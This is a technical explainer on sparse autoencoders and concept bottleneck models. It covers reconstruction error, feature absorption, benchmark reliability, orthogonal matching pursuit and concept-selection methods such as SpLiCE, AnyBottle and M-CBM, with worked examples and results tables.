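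Researchers often call the vector difference between an activation and its reconstruction the autoencoder's "dark matter". Engels and colleagues tested whether this error was only noise in dictionaries for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B by trying to predict it from the original activation. They fitted each predictor to 150,000 activations and tested it on another 97,000.

Their predictors were linear, so each predicted number was a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus a constant. A linear predictor does well when the dictionary has no latent for a concept. If the concept's direction overlaps little with others, the reconstruction misses the concept's whole contribution, and measuring the activation along that direction recovers it. An error that depends on whether a reading was just above or just below a threshold is much harder to predict linearly.

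Linear predictors based on the activation explained between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error vector and between 70% and 95% of the variance in its squared length, so they predicted the error's size more reliably than its direction. The predictable share of the error vector was smaller in larger dictionaries and in those with more active latents, as one would expect if the predictable part contains concepts that larger dictionaries learn.

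In the middle layers studied most closely, the part of the activation that neither the dictionary nor the linear predictor explained stayed roughly constant as the dictionary grew, provided the number of active latents was fixed. Allowing more active latents reduced this unexplained part. In other layers it also fell somewhat with dictionary size, but there were too few dictionaries for a firm comparison. If the middle-layer trend continues, enlarging the dictionary removes only linear error, and the fitted curve suggests that some linear error would also remain.

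Three further tests support treating the two parts separately:

- The length of the nonlinear part was harder to predict than that of the linear part. A sum of nearly perpendicular concepts should have a predictable length, so the nonlinear part probably contains fewer concepts that are waiting for a latent.
- A new sparse autoencoder trained on the nonlinear part left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for one trained on the linear part. This is a modest difference.
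- Restoring either part to the reconstruction repaired the model's loss roughly in proportion to that part's size. The nonlinear error therefore can't be dismissed as noise that the model ignores.

The encoder accounts for only a small part of the reconstruction error. Engels and colleagues kept the decoder's directions fixed and replaced the encoder with a slower search that picked latents for each activation one at a time and adjusted their strengths, keeping the number of active latents the same. Total error fell by 3 to 5%, but the nonlinear part hardly changed. Reconstructions of the components that feed into the layer predicted up to about 10% of the total error, so the dictionaries for those components capture some of what the layer's own dictionary misses.

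Larger dictionaries also tended to fail on the same tokens as smaller ones, so a small dictionary, which takes less compute, can show where a larger one is likely to do badly. The overlap also suggests that some kinds of text produce activations that a sparse sum of directions approximates poorly.

Later work has explained some of the error but has not settled where the constant comes from. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* reports that small dictionaries with 64 active latents left 12 to 33% of the variance outside the leading component unexplained. They still did better than PCA with 64 components, even when PCA could choose different components for each activation. Removing the leading component before training and adding it back afterwards reduced the remaining error by 34% in Qwen-2.5-7B, where that component dominates most. The reduction was only 1 to 5% in the other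 models tested, so in most models the leading component distorts the score but causes little of the error.

Shi and colleagues conclude that the origin of the constant in the scaling curves is still unresolved. Curved concepts alone can't establish a permanent limit, since more latents can always approximate a curve more closely. They also warn that published figures for dark matter refer to different quantities, such as the unexplained variance in Templeton and colleagues' dictionaries and the nonlinear error in Engels and colleagues' experiments.

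An easy way to reduce the linear part of the error may be to give the autoencoder a small extra channel that isn't sparse, as Engels and colleagues propose for future designs. McDougall and colleagues already do something similar in their skip transcoders, which predict an MLP sub-layer's output from its input using a sparse dictionary and an ordinary linear map in parallel. The linear map lowers the error for a given number of active latents. But it receives the whole input vector, so its contribution bypasses the sparse code, and the combined system reaches higher fidelity than the active latents could alone.

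## Whether better reconstruction gives more understandable concepts

The designs in the previous section are meant to lower the reconstruction error at a given active count. Experiments since 2024 have found several ways in which lower error can fail to bring more meaningful latents. Many researchers expect the two to go together because, if only 50 latents may be active, a dictionary whose directions don't match the network's own concepts should reconstruct badly.

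### Latents that split and latents that fall silent

A larger dictionary often splits one concept into several narrower latents. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this feature splitting using an easily checked property, the first letter of a word. They used Google's Gemma 2 2B and Gemma Scope, the suite of open dictionaries that preceded Gemma Scope 2. One dictionary had two latents for the letter L, one for upper case and one for lower case. This kind of splitting does little harm, because a person can recognise both latents and count them together.

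A different failure is harder to notice. In another dictionary, a latent that seemed to mean "starts with S" activated on most words beginning with S but stayed at zero on "short", where a latent for "short" and its variants was active instead. To test whether the "short" latent carried the missing information, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled activations, to recognise words beginning with S. The "short" latent's direction overlapped with the probe's only about a fifth as much as the main latent's did, but the "short" latent activated about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S" to the reconstruction.

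The researchers then asked the model for the first letter of "short" and deleted one latent at a time. Deleting the "short" latent reduced the model's preference for S far more than deleting any other. After they removed the probe's direction from that latent, deleting it no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption. Someone who relied on the "starts with S" latent would wrongly conclude that the model had not registered the first letter of "short".

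### Why training favours absorption

Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "short" has the direction (0, 1), each with strength 1. The word "short" always begins with S, so its activation is (1, 1), while other S words have the activation (1, 0). If 5% of inputs are "short" and 20% are other S words, two dictionaries can reconstruct everything perfectly:

| Latent directions | Strengths for other S words | Strengths for "short" | Average active count | Average sum of strengths |
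|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate: (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Absorbed: (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The absorbed dictionary has a lower L1 penalty and fewer active latents. Its encoder is also easy to learn. The first latent takes the dot product of the activation with (1, −1), which gives 1 for other S words and 0 for "short".

Chanin and colleagues prove a more general version, in which a share δ of the "starts with S" direction moves into the "short" latent. The reconstruction is perfect for every δ between 0 and 1, and the average sum of strengths is

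*p*₁₁(2 − δ) + *p*₁₀

where *p*₁₁ is the probability of "short" and *p*₁₀ the probability of another S word. The sum falls steadily until absorption is complete. At that point it is 0.25 in the example, slightly less than in the table, because the proof doesn't fix the directions at length 1.

TopK and BatchTopK have no L1 penalty, but they also show absorption. If one latent represents "short" and the "starts with S" latent stays inactive, another latent can be used for some other concept, which lowers the error at the same active count. The score improves because the "starts with S" latent has become less reliable.

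Absorption occurred in every language-model dictionary the researchers tested, including hundreds of open ones. It was more common in dictionaries with more latents or fewer active latents. Widening a dictionary therefore tends to improve reconstruction but worsen absorption. The measured rates are probably too low, since they count only cases in which the main latent is completely inactive and one other latent clearly replaces it. In small simulations where the general concept varied in strength, its latent sometimes stayed active but much more weakly than it should have.

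Matryoshka autoencoders, which Bussmann and colleagues proposed in 2025, reduce absorption but reconstruct somewhat less accurately. They nest smaller dictionaries inside the full one and train each of them to reconstruct the activation without the remaining latents. If a smaller dictionary contains the "starts with S" latent but not the "short" latent, it can't represent the first letter of "short" unless the "starts with S" latent fires. With equal weight on the two reconstructions, absorption adds *p*₁₁δ² to the error and reduces the penalty by λ*p*₁₁δ. The best δ is then λ/2, which is close to zero when the penalty is small. This only works when the two latents are in different nested dictionaries. If both are in the smallest one, absorption lowers the loss as before.

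### Too few active latents

Absorption occurs only when one concept always or usually implies another. If the active count is too low, much weaker correlations are enough to corrupt a dictionary. Suppose concepts A and B have perpendicular directions of length 1. Each occurs alone in 10% of inputs, and they occur together in 5%. If the code can use only one latent at a time, the correct dictionary misses one concept whenever both are present, which gives an average squared error of 0.05. Tilting each latent's direction 13 degrees towards the other concept makes each latent a mixture of the two, but it lowers the error to 0.038 because pairs become much easier to reconstruct and single concepts only slightly harder.

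*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) found the same effect in trained autoencoders. The paper generated activations from 50 known concepts with perpendicular directions, with an average of 11 concepts present at a time. An autoencoder with an average of 11 active latents learned the concepts exactly. When the average was only 5, every latent mixed correlated concepts, but the mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct dictionary with 5 active latents. A researcher using the usual plot of error against active count would have rejected the correct dictionary at every count below 11.

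In a smaller experiment, training began with the correct dictionary and an active count slightly too low, and it moved away from that dictionary, so the mixing isn't a failure to find the best solution. Concepts that tend not to occur together also get mixed, but with the opposite sign. For example, a latent for French poetry might include a negative amount of Harry Potter, which is hard to express in any label. An active count that is too high also mixes concepts, but many latents remain correct. Lowering a high count during training repaired the dictionary, whereas raising one that had started too low left many latents wrong.

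Nobody knows the right number of active latents for a real language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average overlap between pairs of latent directions, because latents that contain pieces of the same concepts point in similar directions. In the synthetic data, this overlap was lowest at the correct number. In Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents, and the latents worked best as classifiers at roughly the same number. Many open dictionaries have fewer than 100 active latents.

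A count of 200 shouldn't become a universal target. The curve for one Gemma layer was nearly flat over a wide range, and the researchers recommend their measure mainly for ruling out counts that are clearly too low. They also suspect that some latents in a dictionary can be active too often while others are active too seldom. The first-letter latents fit this suspicion, as they were cleanest at active counts of 25 to 50 in the first half of Gemma 2 2B's layers and 50 to 100 in the second half, and the best count differed between letters.

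### Recovering known concepts

Fifty perpendicular concepts are much easier to separate than the contents of a language model. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested a harder case, with 3,200 concepts in random directions in a 100-dimensional space and an average of 20 present at a time. Each autoencoder had 3,200 latents and an active count of 20, so both settings matched the data.

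When all concepts were equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka autoencoders explained about 67% of the variance but learned almost none of the concepts. Only 3 of the 3,200 concepts had a BatchTopK latent with a cosine similarity above 0.8. Plain TopK learned 99.9% of the concepts. In a more realistic version, some concepts were thousands of times more common than others. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the others only 7 to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

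The uneven frequencies account for much of this gap. In that distribution, the most common 9% of concepts produce nearly 60% of the variance, so a dictionary can reach a high FVE while missing most of the concepts. But the uneven frequencies can't explain why TopK recovered about five times as many concepts as the others at the same FVE.

The same team also ran the four designs on data from Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark whose known concepts are correlated and form hierarchies. Recovery here is the cosine similarity between each true concept and its closest latent, averaged over concepts.

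| Design | FVE, 20 active | Recovery, 20 active | FVE, 100 active | Recovery, 100 active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.897 | 0.644 | 0.947 | 0.825 |
| JumpReLU | 0.844 | 0.441 | 0.889 | 0.499 |
| BatchTopK | 0.799 | 0.322 | 0.891 | 0.489 |
| Matryoshka | 0.773 | 0.309 | 0.840 | 0.375 |

With the same number of active latents, designs with lower error generally recovered the concepts better, so reconstruction is of some use for comparing them. But concept recovery differs greatly between TopK with 20 active latents and BatchTopK with 100, even though their FVE is almost the same. The Matryoshka design has the worst score in every column. Its nesting didn't bring the latents closer to the true concepts overall, though it may still reduce absorption, which this measure doesn't isolate.

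*SynthSAEBench* also reports that autoencoders using matching pursuit reconstructed better without learning the true concepts. Matching pursuit chooses latents one at a time, each to reduce the remaining error. The improvement came from exploiting interference between overlapping concepts. Better reconstruction from a more powerful encoder can therefore make a dictionary look better than it is.

### Random networks and random dictionaries

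Real activations come without a list of correct concepts, so researchers compare dictionaries trained on them with dictionaries trained on controls that should contain few or no concepts worth finding. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. A further control kept the trained weights but replaced each token's vector with fresh random noise, so that the same word got a different vector each time it appeared.

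To score the latents automatically, one language model wrote a label for each latent from passages that activated it, and a language model then used the label to judge whether highlighted words in other passages activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for trained and random weights overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. Trained weights had a clearer advantage in the smallest models.

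The labels on a random network's latents can be correct. Text has a lot of structure before any network processes it, since each word appears in only a few places, and random weights can preserve this structure. Most latents from the random networks activated on one particular word, which made them easy to label and verify. In trained networks, latents in later layers activated on a wider range of words, as one would expect if those layers represent more abstract concepts. A high average score therefore shows that the labels fit, but not that the network learned anything in training. The researchers don't claim that dictionaries for trained networks miss what those networks learned.

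Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network and made parts of the autoencoder random instead. In a "frozen decoder", the latents' directions stay at their random starting values throughout training. In a "soft-frozen decoder", they can move, but their cosine similarity with the starting directions must stay at least 0.8. In a "frozen encoder", the directions along which the autoencoder reads the activation stay random, and training adjusts only the thresholds and the decoder. The table gives results for BatchTopK autoencoders with 73,728 latents and an active count of 160, in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. Probing is the accuracy of a classifier that uses the best one or five latents for a concept, where guessing gives 0.5. Editing is a test from *RAVEL* of whether changing latents can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others.

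| Autoencoder | FVE | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Automatic labels scored 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. The researchers conclude that these tests cannot establish that an autoencoder has learned meaningful concepts. They present this as a criticism of the tests, not of sparse autoencoders in general.

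The controls are only partly random. Both decoder controls have fully trained encoders, and the labels and probes depend only on when and how strongly each latent activates, so these controls could score well because their latents learned something. The soft-frozen directions can also learn. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a given concept has practically no chance of lying within reach of any random starting direction. But a latent that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point can still have a cosine of 0.6 with a concept, whereas two random directions in this model's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02.

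The frozen encoder is the stricter control, and its results are worse, with only about 30% of its latents having label scores above 0.7. Its best single latent still beats guessing in the probing test, partly because some of its tens of thousands of latents will correlate with almost any concept by chance. In repeated runs across three layers of two models, the fully trained autoencoders had a significantly better FVE than the controls in all 30 comparisons. They were significantly better at probing with one latent in 21 of 30, and at editing in 20 of 30. So training usually helps, but by much less than the difference in reconstruction would suggest.

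### Agreement between training runs

If a dictionary's latents were the network's real concepts, retraining it from a different random seed should give roughly the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with 131,000 latents on part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that just 30% of the latents were shared. TopK autoencoders depended more on the seed than those with an L1 penalty, even with similar numbers of active latents, so the design that reconstructed better had less reproducible latents. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating a dictionary as one useful way to divide up the activations, not as a complete list of what the model uses.

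The latents that fail to reappear may not matter much. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each latent was to have a similar counterpart in another run. Across several models and designs, the stable latents accounted for most of the dictionary's ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. Unstable latents each contributed little and mostly responded to rare details of spelling or form. This seems to conflict with the earlier results for plain TopK dictionaries on GPT-2, in which few of the most important latents reappeared. GPT-2 may be an unusual case because of its dominant principal component.

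Gerasimov and colleagues also found that unstable latents often belong to a group of directions that does recur. In the earlier example of weekdays on a circle, the four latents that reconstruct the circle would work equally well if they were all rotated by 30 degrees. Two runs can therefore find exactly the same plane containing the circle but share no latents in it. A person who labels the latents one by one will write two different lists for the same structure. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) likewise warns that functional behaviour doesn't guarantee reproducible latents.

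### Probing, editing and steering

*SAEBench* combines reconstruction measures with tests of what people might do with a dictionary, including probing, absorption, *RAVEL* edits, the removal of spurious correlations and "unlearning" (making a model lose some of its knowledge). *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026), an audit of the benchmark, calls its scores "proxy metrics" because the property of interest is whether latents correspond to meaningful concepts. According to *SynthSAEBench*, benchmarks based on language models are too noisy to show whether a new design is an improvement.

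Probing scores follow reconstruction only loosely. Using more active latents normally lowers the reconstruction error, but in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments the probing scores peaked near 200 active latents and then declined. When Korznikov and colleagues tightened the cosine limit on their soft-frozen decoder from 0.8 to 0.95, the fraction of variance explained fell from 0.785 to 0.691, while the score for probing with one latent fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681.

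No Gemma Scope dictionary had latents that identified a word's first letter as well as a linear classifier trained on the activation itself, which is a simple baseline for probing. When few latents were active, the first-letter latents were usually right when they activated but missed many words. When many were active, they caught more words but made more false identifications. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) compared sparse autoencoders with this baseline on over 100 classification tasks, and Chanin and Garriga-Alonso summarise the result as the autoencoders doing worse. The baseline has an advantage because training can fit it to any direction in the activation using the labels, whereas the autoencoder's latents were learned without labels and the autoencoder has already discarded part of the activation.

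For editing, the baseline can be an edit that does nothing. Such an edit would score about 0.5 on *RAVEL*, which averages success at changing the target fact with success at leaving other facts alone. In a later layer of Gemma 2 2B and a middle layer of Llama 3 8B, the fully trained autoencoders of Korznikov and colleagues scored between 0.51 and 0.53, and the controls between 0.48 and 0.52. Since neither kind was doing much, their similar scores are little evidence about whether random dictionaries are as good as trained ones. The result in the table is more informative because the fully trained and soft-frozen versions both scored above 0.7.

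Chanin and colleagues edited the first-letter latents directly, switching off the latent for the true letter and switching on another. In the best dictionaries this often changed the model's answer, but the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Dictionaries with about 16,000 latents worked better than those with 65,000, although wider dictionaries normally reconstruct better.

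Steering means adding a latent's direction to the activation to push the model's output towards a concept. In AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that low active counts partly explain this. If a latent mixes correlated concepts, steering with it activates them all together, even in combinations that never occur in real text. The mix can also include a negative amount of a concept, which may not mean anything to the model. They didn't test whether sparse autoencoders with a better active count would match the baselines.

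In most of these comparisons, researchers had a concept in mind and labelled examples of it. *Position*, the paper on the uses of sparse autoencoders, argues that dictionaries are better suited to discovering unknown concepts than to detecting or changing known ones. Absorption matters less for discovery, because a "starts with S" latent that misses "short" can still suggest that the model represents first letters. A researcher can then collect examples and train a probe to measure this properly. The dependence on random seeds matters more, because a concept missing from one dictionary may appear in another trained with a different seed.

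## Choosing the fewest concepts for a task or an input

A sparse dictionary may contain thousands of concepts, but a classifier that distinguishes ten breeds of dog may need only a few dozen of them. Finding the best small set is difficult because a dictionary of 15,000 concepts contains about 10³⁵ sets of ten. The problem is NP-hard, as *A Negative Result on Gradient Matching for Selective Backprop* (2023) notes, so no known algorithm can solve it quickly in every case. Most methods therefore choose one concept at a time.

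### Orthogonal matching pursuit

The standard method is orthogonal matching pursuit (OMP). It keeps track of a residual, the part of the activation that the chosen concepts don't yet explain. At first this is the whole activation. Each round has three steps:

1. Take the dot product of the residual with every concept's direction, and choose the concept with the largest result, ignoring its sign.
2. Recompute the weights of all the chosen concepts so that their weighted sum is as close as possible to the activation.
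3. Subtract this sum from the activation to get the new residual.

Suppose a photograph's activation is (6, 4, 1), and the dictionary has four concepts, each with a direction of length 1. The table gives the dot products at the start of each round.

| Concept | Direction | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beach | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 6.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | (1, 0, 0) | 6 | 1.92 | 0 |
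| Ball | (0, 0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Snow | (0, 0.6, −0.8) | 1.6 | −1.66 | −0.8 |
| Squared error after the round | | 6.76 | 1 | 0 |

The first round selects "beach" with a weight of 6.8. Subtracting 6.8 × (0.6, 0.8, 0) leaves a residual of (1.92, −1.44, 1), and the squared error falls from 53 to 6.76. The second round selects "dog". The best weights for the pair are 5 for "beach" and 3 for "dog", which give (6, 4, 0) and leave a squared error of 1. Adding "ball" then reduces the error to zero.

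The weight of "beach" drops from 6.8 to 5 because the two directions overlap, so in the first round "beach" also accounted for part of the dog. Without the second step, its weight would stay at 6.8 and the error after two rounds would be 3.07 instead of 1. Recomputing the weights also makes the residual perpendicular to every chosen concept, so their dot products with it are 0 in later rounds. *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) states this property as a formula.

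OMP makes the best immediate choice in each round, which may not lead to the best set. If the activation is (1, 1, 0), the concepts (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) rebuild it exactly. But if the dictionary also contains (2/3, 2/3, 1/3), OMP chooses that concept first, because its dot product with the activation is 1.33, compared with 1 for each of the others. After the second round, the reconstruction still misses a tenth of the activation's squared length.

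The same approach can choose questions to ask about an input. Information Pursuit picks the question whose answer would be most informative about the label, given the answers so far. This takes a lot of computation because the best question depends on every earlier answer. *Enhancing Performance of Explainable AI Models with Constrained Concept Refinement* (2025) describes a result showing that, under certain assumptions, the projections used in OMP can replace this calculation.

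### Describing an image vector in words

Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, rebuilt CLIP's image vectors from a fixed vocabulary. They took the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases from a large collection of image captions, after removing near-duplicates. CLIP's text network gives each one a vector, and these vectors form the matrix *C*. For an image vector *z*, SpLiCE finds the weights *w* that minimise

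‖*Cw* − *z*‖² + 2λ × (sum of the weights)

where no weight can be negative. This is a problem of the same kind as in the beach example, but the L1 penalty limits the number of words and the solver adjusts all the weights together. Bhalla and colleagues ruled out negative weights because a negative amount of "tiger" has no clear meaning. They also subtracted the average image vector and the average word vector first, since CLIP places images and text in separate regions of the space.

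The results are easy to read. For ImageNet's curly-coated retrievers, a breed with black, poodle-like fur, the main concepts were "poodle", "retriever dog" and "black dog". Removing concepts also had some of the expected effects. When the researchers set the weights for glasses to zero on photographs of celebrities, accuracy at detecting glasses fell from 88% to 69%, while accuracy at identifying gender fell only from 97% to 96%.

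A few words were enough for many classification tasks. In zero-shot classification, CLIP picks the class whose name best matches the image vector. With 20 to 35 words, accuracy fell from 92% to 83% on one set of photographs and from 90% to 86% on another, but by no more than one point on two others. With 512 words, accuracy on ImageNet matched the original 55.2%. In a separate test on CIFAR-100, a classifier trained on the original vectors scored 0.96 on vectors rebuilt from three words and 0.97 on vectors rebuilt from 23 words, matching its score on the originals.

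The rebuilt vectors were much less faithful. When Bhalla and colleagues replaced the vocabulary with 15,000 random directions, the cosine similarity to the original vectors was often at least as high, although zero-shot accuracy was much worse. They suggest that CLIP's vectors also contain non-semantic "noise", which words can't express. Gaps in the vocabulary probably contribute too, at least to the classification errors. Many ImageNet classes are animals that are hard to name in two words, and adding the class names to the vocabulary improved accuracy considerably.

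### Enough for the task or enough for the activation

*A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) points out that SpLiCE is mainly a method for interpreting vectors rather than classifying images. It optimizes only for closeness to the vector, but it does better at classification than at reconstruction because a classifier uses only a small part of the vector.

Suppose a linear classifier takes a vector of 512 numbers, computes a score for each of ten classes, and picks the highest. Its answer depends only on the differences between scores, which depend on at most nine directions in the vector space. A code that preserves only those nine directions therefore leaves every answer unchanged, but if the vectors vary equally in all 512 directions, its FVE is only 9/512, or about 0.02. So a set of concepts can be task-sufficient without being activation-sufficient. The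 reverse can also happen. Losing the rare concept described earlier barely changes the FVE, even if that concept determines the answer.

To find a small set of concepts that is sufficient for a task, a researcher can choose concepts that help predict the label or the classifier's output, rather than those that help reconstruct the activation.

### Lists that work at any length

In *Matryoshka Concept Bottleneck Models*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) put human-labelled concepts in a fixed order before training. Each new concept *c* has the highest value of

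*I*(*c*; *y*) − average of *I*(*c*; *s*) over the concepts *s* already chosen

where *y* is the label. The first term measures how informative the concept is about the label, and the second how much it repeats concepts already on the list. "Has red breast" and "has red chest" are both useful for recognising a robin, but once one is on the list the other adds almost nothing.

The model has a separate final layer for each of several list lengths, such as the first 8 concepts or the first 16, and trains them all together. These are its accuracies on the birds, on a large set of images with attribute labels (LAD), and on photographs of celebrities, where the label is "attractive":

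| Concepts used | Birds | LAD | Celebrities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 40.9% | 7.8% | 79.4% |
| 16 | 63.2% | 14.6% | 79.5% |
| 32 | 71.8% | 35.4% | 79.5% |
| 64 | 73.2% | 67.3% | – |
| 128 | – | 94.6% | – |
| All | 73.2% (112) | 97.9% (256) | 79.6% (40) |

A third of the bird concepts are enough for nearly full performance, whereas LAD needs at least half of its concepts. The order matters most when the list is short. With eight bird concepts, the F1 score, which balances missed and false identifications, was 34% in the chosen order and about 3% in random order.

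Chen and colleagues also claim that the ordering reduces the number of concepts a person must check from linear to logarithmic in the length of the list. For their theorem, they assume that the list grows by a factor *r* at each level and that the probability of needing a further level shrinks by a factor γ. The number of concepts checked is logarithmic only if γ equals 1/*r*, and it grows as a power of the list length if γ is larger. On the birds they measured a γ of 0.9636. If that is the rate per level and the list doubles each time, the number checked is proportional to the list length to the power 0.95, which is almost linear.

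The results look better in the celebrity experiment, where accuracy is nearly perfect after a person corrects three concepts. But the data set has only 40 attributes, including "attractive", so a list of 40 concepts may contain the label itself.

### AnyBottle

In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) choose concepts from a sparse autoencoder, so nobody has to label them. In their image experiments, the autoencoder has 8,192 latents and takes as input the vectors that a fixed image network produces for each image patch. A latent's strength for the whole image is its highest strength in any patch.

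A small neural network, the "teacher", learns to predict the label from the image network's output without any concept bottleneck. The "student" is a linear classifier that can use only the selected latents. Each round adds one latent to the student:

1. Fit a weighted sum of the selected latents, plus a constant, to the teacher's outputs across all the training images. The residual is whatever the fit misses.
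2. Take the images with the largest residuals and find their "blind spots", the patches that affect the teacher's output but not the student's.
3. Make a shortlist of latents that are strongly active in the blind spots of several images.
4. Add the latent on the shortlist that best matches the residual, then retrain the student.

This adapts OMP by changing what the vectors represent. In the beach example, each concept was a direction in the activation space and the target was one activation. Here each concept is represented by a list of its strengths across the data set, and the target is all of the teacher's outputs, so the result is a single set of latents for the task. In one run on ten varied ImageNet classes, the 11th round added a latent for toothed chains, which helped with chainsaws, and the 15th added one for small spheres, which helped with golf balls.

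After selection, the student trains again with nested dropout. Each training step picks a random length, keeps that many latents from the start of the list and sets the rest to zero. With 34 latents, the first is kept in every step and the last in only one step in 34. The classifier therefore learns to predict from any number of latents taken from the start of the list.

The student can stop early on easy inputs by reading latents in order only until its probability for one class passes a threshold. It needed two concepts to pass 90% for a photograph of a gorilla and three for one of a boxer dog. For a polar bear, it needed five to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%. These are selected examples, and the student would also stop early if it assigned a high probability to the wrong class.

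The table gives the number of latents selected and the student's accuracy minus the teacher's, in percentage points. The last two columns come from a comparison in which the researchers added latents at random.

| Task | Selected latents | Gap | Random latents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 varied classes | 34 | +0.3 | 185 | +0.2 |
| 10 dog breeds | 37 | −1.8 | 129 | −1.4 |
| 15 machines | 110 | +0.3 | 265 | +0.4 |
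| 20 animals and machines | 76 | −0.3 | 150 | −0.9 |
| 102 flowers | 166 | +1.1 | 231 | +1.0 |
| 7 skin conditions | 447 | −2.2 | 428 | −11.7 |

Much of the reduction from 8,192 latents doesn't depend on careful selection. On every task except the skin conditions, a few hundred random latents came within about 1.5 points of the teacher. Selection reduced the average number of latents from 231 to 145, and the selected latents each responded to more similar image regions. Selection improved accuracy most on the skin conditions, where random latents did badly.

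Stammer and colleagues also compared AnyBottle with four concept bottleneck methods that need no hand labels. AnyBottle used fewer concepts than the other methods on all but one data set. Its gap to its teacher was as small or smaller, except on the skin-condition data set, where a method with about ten times as many concepts came closer to its own teacher. The methods used different image networks, so the comparison isn't exact.

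The text experiments compare AnyBottle with a linear classifier that has access to the whole dictionary. Both reached 90.4% accuracy when sorting news articles by topic, but the linear classifier used 31,477 active latents and AnyBottle used 94. When classifying sentences from medical abstracts, AnyBottle reached 76.0% with 100 latents, while the linear classifier reached 73.6% with 25,893. But AnyBottle's results depend on the teacher. When the teacher for the medical sentences was a small language model that was barely better than chance, AnyBottle reached 43.8%, while the linear classifier reached 70.9%. If a teacher relies on a misleading shortcut, AnyBottle will select latents that reproduce that shortcut.

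The number of concepts a task needs also depends on the dictionary and on how precise the strengths are. The ten varied classes needed 34 latents when the researchers adjusted the autoencoder to preserve the teacher's output on each task, but 81 with the unadjusted dictionary. They needed 90 when yes-or-no values replaced the graded strengths. Each graded strength can carry more than one bit, so a shorter list of concepts isn't necessarily a narrower bottleneck.

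### For the whole task, for a class and for an input

A model can need thousands of concepts for a whole task but only a few to explain one prediction. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 2,648 concepts for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. Some classes need more concepts than others. ImageNet's pineapples, for example, may be peeled or growing in a field, so the class needs concepts for both, but one photograph usually needs only some of them.

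The number of effective concepts (NEC), described earlier, counts weights per class, so it doesn't capture this distinction. With three classes, an NEC of 5 allows at most 15 concepts in the whole model, however varied the images are. De Santis and colleagues instead propose the number of contributing concepts (NCC). A concept's contribution to a class is the absolute value of its score times its weight. For each image and class, NCC is the smallest number of concepts that make up a chosen share of the total contribution, usually 95%. The reported figure is the average over all images and classes.

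For example, six concepts might contribute 4, 3, 2, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to a class, for a total of 10. The three largest make up 90% and the four largest 96%, so the NCC is 4, although the class has six non-zero weights. The remaining 4% could still determine which of two closely scored classes the model predicts, because NCC doesn't measure the margin between them.

Building a mechanistic CBM (M-CBM) starts with training a sparse autoencoder on an existing image classifier and removing the latents that are almost never active. The language model GPT-4.1 names each remaining latent from example images, then labels about 1,000 images by whether they contain the named concept. A new concept layer learns from these labels, and a sparse final layer predicts the class. The finished model leaves out the latents because a latent's name is only a hypothesis about what activates it.

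The table gives accuracy at an NCC of 5, then average accuracy over NCCs of 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30. DN-CBM's concepts are the latents of a sparse autoencoder trained on CLIP.

| Model | Birds | Skin lesions | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 76.7% | 79.4% | 76.2% |
| M-CBM | 73.7% / 74.2% | 72.8% / 75.5% | 72.2% / 73.6% |
| VLG-CBM, modified | 69.1% / 72.3% | 64.6% / 72.6% | – |
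| Label-free CBM | 58.1% / 71.1% | 61.4% / 67.6% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| DN-CBM | 48.1% / 66.2% | 43.9% / 56.1% | 60.2% / 70.0% |

With about five concepts per decision, M-CBM scores 3 to 7 points below the original classifier. Its advantage over the other concept models is largest at this limit and shrinks when more concepts can contribute.

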